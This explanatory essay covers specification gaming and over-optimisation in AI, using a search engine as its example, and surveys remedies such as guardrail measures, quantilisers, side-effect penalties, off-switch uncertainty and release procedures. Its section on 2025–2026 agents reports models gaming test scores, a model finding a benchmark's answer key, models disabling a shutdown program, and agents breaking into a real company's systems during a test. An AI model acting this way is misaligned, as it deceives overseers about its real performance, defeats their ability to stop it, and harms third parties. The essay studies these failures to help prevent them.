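The usual examples don't help the argument. Kaufman (2017), in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, complained that when sceptics asked him what the danger looked like, he had no example that he could see happening. The examples he collected included a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, another that turns it into computers for calculating pi, and a third, called Turry, that practises writing thank-you notes, kills everyone and covers the planet with stacks of the notes. He said that these all seemed silly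 and left obvious openings for people to ask "but why wouldn't you just". He found it much easier to give examples for other threats to humanity.

Kaufman's complaint about silly examples is fair, because they skip the steps where somebody would normally notice and intervene, though their silliness doesn't refute the argument. Search offers more ordinary examples. Suppose the woman's race is full and she asks an agent to get her a place as soon as one comes free. Checking the organisers' website more often improves its chances, so it checks fifty times a second, and the site goes down for everyone. The designers would have limited how often it checks if they had thought of it. But this example requires only a badly limited goal, and one where the agent resists being switched off would be much harder to make convincing.

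### Would a clever system know what we meant?

Most people's first reaction to these stories is that a machine clever enough to cause a disaster would surely understand that nobody wanted one. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, developed this objection most fully in a 2014 paper about a "maverick nanny". Its programmers tell the nanny, an AI, to make people happy, and it forces everyone onto a dopamine drip despite their protests. He argued that such a machine would have to ignore almost everything it knew about happiness and about its programmers.

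He preferred designs in which thousands of weak constraints act together, roughly as the brain uses many small clues to recognise a face. Such a system would choose the drip only if thousands of constraints failed at once. He also thought that critics shouldn't assume the engineers had left out an obvious safeguard, since the claim was that disaster could follow even when the engineers had done their best.

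The usual reply is that understanding a wish differs from being built to follow it. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at Yudkowsky's institute, made this point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. People know that evolution shaped them to leave descendants, but they still use contraception. In Leinster's story, Joe knew exactly whom Laurine was looking for, while the Outcome Pump worked without understanding anything.

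Loosemore expects better understanding to lead to better behaviour, which should hold if the same part of a system both interprets the wish and picks the action. But an answer engine may contain a language model that could explain in detail why the woman needs an honest answer, while its training rewarded answers that got a thumbs-up, whether or not they used that knowledge.

Loosemore's constraints would help most if they failed independently. If each of 1,000 independent constraints had a 10% chance of being wrong, half of them would almost never be wrong at once. But if the constraints are learned from the same ratings, a single bias in those ratings could skew hundreds of them in the same direction. People also disagree so much about some questions, such as whether to alarm a patient for her own good, that no set of constraints would satisfy everyone.

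### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported how often it had caught OpenAI's model o3 gaming the score in its tests. This happened in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on software tasks and 39 of 128 runs (30%) on AI research tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

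METR also asked o3 whether one of these tricks was what the user would have wanted, and it answered no ten times out of ten. This favours Bensinger's side, because the model could identify what people meant and had gamed the score anyway. It isn't quite proof, because a model may answer correctly when asked directly but never consider the question during a task. o3 is also an old model now, so its rates are weak evidence about current models.

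Search agents have shown the same behaviour, but less often. In March 2026 Anthropic reported results for its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two of them, the model worked out which test it was taking and found the answer key. Anthropic didn't count this as misbehaviour, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it also means that finding the answer key can satisfy the goal "find the answer". The calculator habit in OpenAI's models was rarer still, at one response in 2,800 for GPT-5.4.

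Failing to follow the user's intent is much more common than gaming, at least for answer engines. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, usually without expressing any doubt. The Tow Center had chosen excerpts that led to the right article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so a plain ranker was the better choice for this job. Most of the errors were probably ordinary mistakes, and the tools have changed since then.

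Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that several models working through simple maths problems sometimes disabled a program that was about to shut them down. Omohundro's argument predicts this. But two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated the experiment and told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. The models they tried then stopped resisting. Palisade later found that some other models still resisted at times, even with explicit instructions. Much of the original behaviour may therefore have come from confusion about which instruction took priority. Such confusion is a more ordinary fault than a will to survive, but it would still leave a person unable to stop the system.

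The most serious case so far came in July 2026. METR reported in August that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, apparently to understand how the test was scored.

These results don't support a single rate of misbehaviour for agents. Gaming rates range from one in 2,800 to nearly one in three, and depend heavily on whether the system can see how it is scored and whether a shortcut exists. Kaufman could find an example more easily today, but none of these agents pursued a plan over several years, which the paperclip stories require.

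So designers should decide task by task how much the system may do on its own, and the delay caused by caution varies more than Gwern's argument implies. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps of two seconds each to deal with the woman's knee, and she needs ten seconds to approve a step. If she approves every step, the job takes six minutes instead of one. If she approves only the two that are hard to undo, booking the physiotherapist and withdrawing from the race, it takes 80 seconds.

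Her approval is worth much less if she sees only the agent's cheerful summary. Gwern relays the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the drawback a person would care about most. Before she agrees to withdraw, she should see the organisers' own page, including the notice that entry fees are not refundable.

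## Limiting the optimisation and watching for harm

Seeing the organisers' page before she agrees protects the woman from one bad decision, but it doesn't protect the clinic, other patients, or people who search next year. To protect them, the team has to limit the optimisation itself, and it makes sense to start with the easiest remedies.

### Adding more measures

A guardrail measure is a second number that must not get worse while the main measure rises. Suppose the team in the example of 100 queries adds a rule that the engine must answer at least 12 hard questions, as many as it did before. The rule blocks steering people towards easy questions, which leaves 6 hard questions answered, and losing everyone with a hard question, which leaves none. It allows the real improvement, with which the engine answers 15.

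The rule has to use a count rather than a percentage. Steering would meet a requirement to answer 40% of hard questions, because the engine answers 6 of the 15 hard questions it still receives.

Somebody also has to decide which questions are hard. Suppose a program does the labelling, and an update moves seven easy questions into the hard group. The engine answers 95% of those, so the steering version now records 12.65 answers to hard questions and passes. Under a percentage rule, labelling the hardest questions easy would help a version pass, because it raises the percentage answered among the remaining hard questions. A team that tries several labelling programs and keeps the one that blocks the fewest releases will get the same result without meaning to cheat. The team could pay outsiders to label a sample by the first words each person typed, before the search box suggested anything,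 but it would need to replace the sample regularly.

A guardrail also needs a lot of data. With only 30 hard questions, an unchanged engine will answer fewer than 12 about 43% of the time by chance.

Teams often add several measures, which lets a large gain in one offset a collapse in another. One of Marinos's readers suggested multiplying them instead. Suppose one version of the engine scores 10 for relevance, 10 for speed and 1 for the range of its sources, while another scores 6, 7 and 7. The first version wins by 21 to 20 if the scores are added, but loses by 100 to 294 if they are multiplied. Multiplying still lets the engine halve one measure without lowering its total score if it doubles another, so it is a poor safeguard when clicks are easy to double. It also fails for measures that can fall below zero, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

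People stop paying attention to measures when there are too many of them. The animal scientist Temple Grandin judges the treatment of cattle partly by how many fall down. This simple count reflects their health, their breeding and the state of the floor. A similar count for a search engine would be less reliable, because publishers try to manipulate such measures.

### What happens to the things nobody measures

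However many measures a team adds, it will probably leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about when this must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A machine maximises a measure that covers only some of the attributes.

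The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. This usually holds when each extra unit of something is worth less than the last or takes more to obtain. The second is that at least one unmeasured attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains. If both hold, optimising the measure eventually lowers people's welfare below any chosen level, whichever attributes the measure covers and whatever method the machine uses. Without the first condition, there is always some incomplete measure and some way of optimising it that avoids this outcome.

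Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The measure covers only revenue and engagement. With a starting point chosen for easy arithmetic, and zero as the lowest possible level, the optimisation goes like this:

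| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measure | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first half of the optimisation benefits people. The last step raises the measure by only 0.14 but lowers total value by 1.86. If the designers also measured diversity, the service would end with a total value of 17.3, which is better than at the start but below the best possible 20.

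The theorem is less alarming for a search engine than it sounds. A clinic can't have fewer than zero visitors, which limits the harm from losing them, and real teams stop optimising long before the measure reaches its maximum. Better software can also improve results without making anyone worse off, at least for a while. But the theorem is still a good reason not to rely on a longer list of measures alone.

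### Stopping early

Since the early gains are the safest, a team can stop sooner. In Gao's experiment with reward models, the best version came somewhere in the middle of the optimisation. To find that point, the team checks the system with a better, more expensive measure that is not used in training. For example, physiotherapists could grade 200 answers after each round, and the team could stop when the grades stop rising.

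This check costs money, and it gradually becomes less reliable if the team uses it too often. If the team grades 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest grade, luck will have inflated that grade by nearly two standard errors on average. The check also misses anything that takes months to appear, such as the clinic's decision to stop updating its page.

Recent work tries to restrain training instead of ending it. Training a language model means adjusting its internal numbers in many small steps. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the direction of these steps changed much more when a model learned to exploit shortcuts than in a clean run, where it did not. They therefore restricted training to the directions seen in a clean run. In tests on mathematical problems, this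 delayed the shortcuts and preserved more of the model's real ability. The delay is useful to a team that is going to stop training anyway, but the method requires a run that the team knows to be clean.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for limiting optimisation. It considers fixed goals that score a machine only on outcomes, rather than judging its actions directly, for instance by how closely they imitate a person's. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable machine with such a goal tends to cause a catastrophe, because a safe goal would require the designers to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under these conditions. The paper gives the example of an untrained program working on an electricity grid's software, which would struggle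 to get a single change accepted.

They also prove that limiting the machine's ability by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces something valuable. That is more encouraging than a plain warning, but the team would still have to find the right amount. A ranker is also very different from the machines the paper is about.

### Accepting an answer that is good enough

A team can also search widely without insisting on the top score. Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* explains why. It imagines searching through every possible future world for the one that people would approve of most after inspecting it. Some of these are siren worlds, which look irresistible but hide terrible suffering. Others are marketing worlds, which hide nothing in particular but are built entirely to impress the inspector.

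A search for the world that looks best when inspected is unlikely to pick a really good one, since nobody designed the good world to look good. Its people, for example, don't announce their happiness for the benefit of observers. Extra inspections don't solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that pass those too.

An answer engine that writes thousands of drafts and shows the highest-rated one does a small version of searching through possible universes, which one reader objected that nobody can do. He didn't understand how he could be "seduced by a siren that can't sing to me". But among enough drafts about the woman's knee, some will get very high ratings for reasons unconnected with her knee.

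Armstrong's main remedy is to choose at random among all the worlds that people would call pretty good. Marketing worlds score highest, but acceptable worlds greatly outnumber them. He also considers searching fewer worlds, but while a thousand random ones would almost certainly include no siren world, they would probably include nothing worth having either. He guesses that finding a good world would take at least a trillion. It may be better to limit the search to realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions produce about 33 million possible worlds, all reachable by choices that matter.

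### Quantilisers

The most precise version of "good enough" is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It starts from a trusted set of actions, such as things people ordinarily do. It ranks them by the measure, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. The institute's announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), explains that this limits the damage from a bad measure:

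expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the trusted set) ÷ q

When a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 discards all but a tenth of the trusted set, each remaining action becomes ten times as likely as before. Expected harm can therefore rise at most tenfold, so if ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.001, the quantiliser has an expected harm of at most 0.01.

Suppose the trusted set is 1,000 answers by physiotherapists and exactly one would injure the woman. In the worst case, the measure ranks that answer first.

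| q | Answers to choose from | Chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is ordinary optimisation. Picking the best of ten answers drawn from the same set also has a limit of about 0.01, because the harmful answer has to be among the ten to be chosen. There is no such protection when picking the best of 100,000.

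Even a small chance of harm per answer adds up in a search engine. If the engine gives a million answers a day, a 0.1% chance means about 1,000 harmful answers a day, and a 1% chance means about 10,000.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted set. Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that teachers may forget to mention some failures in their instructions, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. Careful answers from physiotherapists meet this condition, but popular web pages don't, because many have alarming titles and a quantiliser that ranks them by clicks will choose from the most alarming tenth.

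MIRI notes that quantilisers also do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Repetition is a problem because, if an agent quantilises each step separately with *q* = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three steps can become 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simple games, each with a flawed measure of success. A car meant to cross a hill got points for being far to the right, so the optimiser parked it on the right-hand slope. A one-legged robot meant to hop got points for leaning forward, so it fell over. In a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored for ever.

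The quantilisers learned from recordings of people playing, and they beat the optimiser in all three games. Compared with a program that just imitated the recordings without using the measure, they were clearly better only in the hopping robot game, with *q* at 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. A search team with good examples might reasonably conclude that copying them will often be enough.

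In his theory, the guarantee also holds only if the value missing from the measure has an upper limit. Otherwise a few trusted actions with enormous unmeasured benefits could offset some terrible ones in the average, and the quantiliser might keep only the terrible ones. Only the pinball game met this condition, yet quantilisers did best in a different game.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues analysed a related agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for cases where some of the scores are false. The agent explores everything, then chooses at random among the places that scored above a threshold. If few scores are false, it loses little on average. Suppose 100 web pages pass the threshold and five of them have bought links. A random choice picks a manipulated page 5% of the time, whereas ranking by score would nearly always put one first. But the owner of the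 brace shop can make another thousand pages within days, and then most of the pages above the threshold will be his.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, where the best-of-many method has the same weakness. It assumes that the scoring model is roughly right about typical answers and unreliable about strange ones, so the less typical an answer is, the larger the penalty it subtracts from its score. This should remove many answers that win because of the scorer's mistakes, but it may also remove a correct answer about a rare knee condition because few people write about the condition.

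### Penalising side effects

None of these remedies looks at side effects directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine could keep every unmeasured attribute exactly as it was, any rise in the measure would be a real gain. They admit this is hard to arrange, since the list of attributes is long and mostly unknown. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that don't need the list:

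score = measure − λ × side effects

The designers use the number λ to set how much side effects count. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed defining side effects by relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, the program calculates how much harder that state is to reach than if the program had done nothing. Moving a vase gets almost no penalty, but breaking it gets a large one because every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable.

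Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a different penalty, attainable utility preservation. The designers choose some extra goals, which can be random, and penalise the agent when an action changes how well it could achieve them compared with doing nothing. Suppose one extra goal is to get a different patient an appointment on Thursday. If 20 slots are free, booking one barely changes the chance of success, but booking 19 greatly reduces it. The agent therefore loses points for booking 19 slots to simplify the question of who is free on Thursday.

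Both penalties depend on what would have happened otherwise. If designers compare the world with its starting state, the agent may stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna's test games, a robot with this penalty prevents a customer from eating his sushi, because eating it is irreversible. If designers compare the world with one where the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work, for example by putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would have smashed it. Comparing the world with one where the agent stops acting now removes that incentive, but the agent then has less reason to clean up delayed damage from its earlier actions.

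Researchers have tested these penalties mainly in small simulated worlds. But in 2020, Turner and two colleagues showed that one random extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects in a larger simulation based on patterns of living and dying cells.

In a search engine, the penalties suit agents much better than rankers or answer engines. When an agent books 19 appointments, it does the harm in one action, which the penalty can catch. An answer engine draws visitors away from the clinic over many answers, each of which loses the clinic at most one visit and makes no state of the world noticeably harder to reach. Doing nothing isn't a neutral comparison either, since a search engine that did nothing would leave millions of people without an answer.

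### Leaving the system unsure of the goal

A system could also treat its measure as a clue to what people want and ask them when the clue isn't enough. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed a simple case in which a robot can act, do nothing, or let a person decide. If the person knows what they want, letting them decide is at least as good for the robot as either alternative, because they will allow good actions and block bad ones.

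Suppose an agent is considering whether to withdraw the woman from her race. Withdrawing her has a value of 10 if she would want it and −20 if she wouldn't, and interrupting her to ask subtracts 1.

| Chance that she wants to withdraw | Do nothing | Withdraw her | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −18.5 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| 99% | 0 | 9.7 | 8.9 |

The agent should ask whenever the chance is between 10% and 95%. Above 95%, it withdraws her without asking, so the outcome depends on whether its confidence is justified. An agent that learned from thousands of injured runners who were happy to withdraw may be 99% confident that a woman wants to withdraw when she would rather limp to the finish. Asking also stops helping if she taps "yes" without reading, because the agent then does what it would have done anyway, only later. If the company's measure penalises questions, training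 will tend to produce a more confident agent.

The designers can apply the same idea to the measure itself. In the recommendation service example, revenue and engagement were the right things to raise at the start because raising them took less attention. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 used 3 of the 100 units of attention, while raising well-being from 7 to 8 would have used 15. Once all four quantities reached 5, revenue and engagement were no longer easier to raise than the others. A team that reviewed its measure at that point would have stopped with the highest possible total.

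Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular reviews can guarantee improvement if the machine meets two conditions. First, it must not waste resources, because a machine that destroyed a great deal for a tiny gain would have to be switched off at once. Second, it must not change the world faster than people can notice and respond. If the machine can also hold the remaining attributes fixed, repeated trades between the attributes that matter most and least at the time lead to the best possible state. A search engine fails the second condition if its engineers change the weights every week but count new web pages only once a year.

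### Choosing a different goal

Sometimes a measure tracks its goal well, but the goal itself is the problem. Coghlan and colleagues compare four roles that a search engine could play: customer servant, librarian, journalist and teacher. They apply these roles to searches about COVID-19, where giving people what they want, showing the range of opinion and following the medical evidence could lead to different results.

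The woman's query shows how much the choice matters. The roles might work out like this for her, each with its own measure and its own side effects:

| Role | What the woman gets | A measure that would suit it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer servant | Whatever she seems to want, perhaps permission to run | Satisfaction | She runs and gets hurt |
| Librarian | A varied set of good sources | Quality and range of the sources | She has no time to read them |
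| Journalist | Checked facts and the main disagreements | Accuracy and balance | A fringe view gets equal space |
| Teacher | An explanation of how to judge the pain herself | What she understands a week later | She gets a lecture when she wanted an opening time |

The clinic does best if the search engine acts like a librarian and sends people to sources. According to Coghlan and colleagues, search based on language models is becoming more like a teacher. That could help people who hold dangerous misconceptions. But a teacher decides what others ought to learn, so a company with 90% of the market would be making that decision for most of the world.

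*Did You Find It on the Internet?* argues that the values critics commonly propose for search engines conflict with one another and lead to incompatible rankings, so adopting a set of principles doesn't settle how to rank results. The team will have to give something up, and it should record what. It could also give the engine different roles for different queries, such as a servant for opening times and a librarian for politics, provided somebody checks how the engine sorts the queries.

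### Releasing a new version

Suppose the team now wants to release a version that answers questions about injuries at the top of the page. The release procedure has five parts: a written list of expected side effects, a trial with a long-term comparison group, guardrail measures, a named person who can stop the release, and a rule for when that person must stop it.

The team writes the list before anyone sees the results, because a bad number is easy to explain away afterwards. The list for this release might start as follows, with invented thresholds that a real team would have to debate.

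| Expected side effect | Guardrail measure | Stop if | When to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics lose visitors | Clicks to outside sites per 1,000 searches | It falls by more than 10% | After one week |
| People with hard questions get worse service | Hard questions answered, using outsiders' labels | It falls by more than 3% | After two weeks |
| Searchers become anxious | Searches about surgery, compared with the other group | It is more than 20% higher | After three months |
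| Writers stop publishing | New pages about injuries | It falls by more than 10% | After six months |
| A few people get dangerous advice | Reviewers' reading of answers that users loved | They confirm one serious case | Every week |

The comparison group is a random set of people who keep the old version at least long enough for the slowest effect in the table that the comparison can detect to appear. If the new version is better, those people go without it for months. The comparison also can't detect every effect. Both groups search the same web, so if writers stop publishing, both groups suffer equally and the comparison shows no difference. To detect that effect, the team could release the new version for searches about knees first and compare the number of new pages about knees with the number about hips.

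Small trials often fail to detect harm. Suppose the current engine answers 40% of hard questions, the new version answers 37%, and each is tested on 1,000 questions. About 72% of the time, the difference will not be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a team that treats "no significant fall" as a pass will usually approve the worse version. With 10,000 questions in each group, the team would miss the fall only about 1% of the time. It is safer to require evidence that any fall is smaller than the agreed limit, so that a trial that is too small to provide this evidence counts as a failure.

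Detecting rare harms takes even more data. The calculator habit in OpenAI's model appeared in about one response in 2,800. A team that read 1,000 random responses would have had a 70% chance of seeing none, and it would have had to read about 8,500 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This is why the method in the last row of the table is to read suspicious answers instead of random ones.

Each added guardrail makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 independent guardrails gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a harmless release will set off at least one of them 64% of the time, and people will soon learn to ignore them. Reducing each guardrail's false alarm rate to 0.25% lowers that 64% to about 5%, but the guardrails will then miss more real problems. Monitoring a shorter list of serious harms probably works better.

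A named person should have the authority to stop the release, with a deputy to cover holidays. That person's bonus shouldn't depend on the main measure. They also need a reliable way to stop the release. In Leinster's story, the technicians couldn't turn off the tank because everything else ran on it, so the team should keep the old version running and practise going back to it before the trial starts. Going back restores the ranking within minutes, but it won't bring back a clinic's page that has already closed, which is a good reason to start with 1% of users and increase the share slowly.

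Finally, the rule for stopping should cover testers' doubts as well as numbers. Expert testers were uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, and the team could have had a rule to delay the release if two testers independently reported the same worry, until somebody had investigated it. Some of those delays would be unnecessary, and the team should decide in advance how many it can tolerate.
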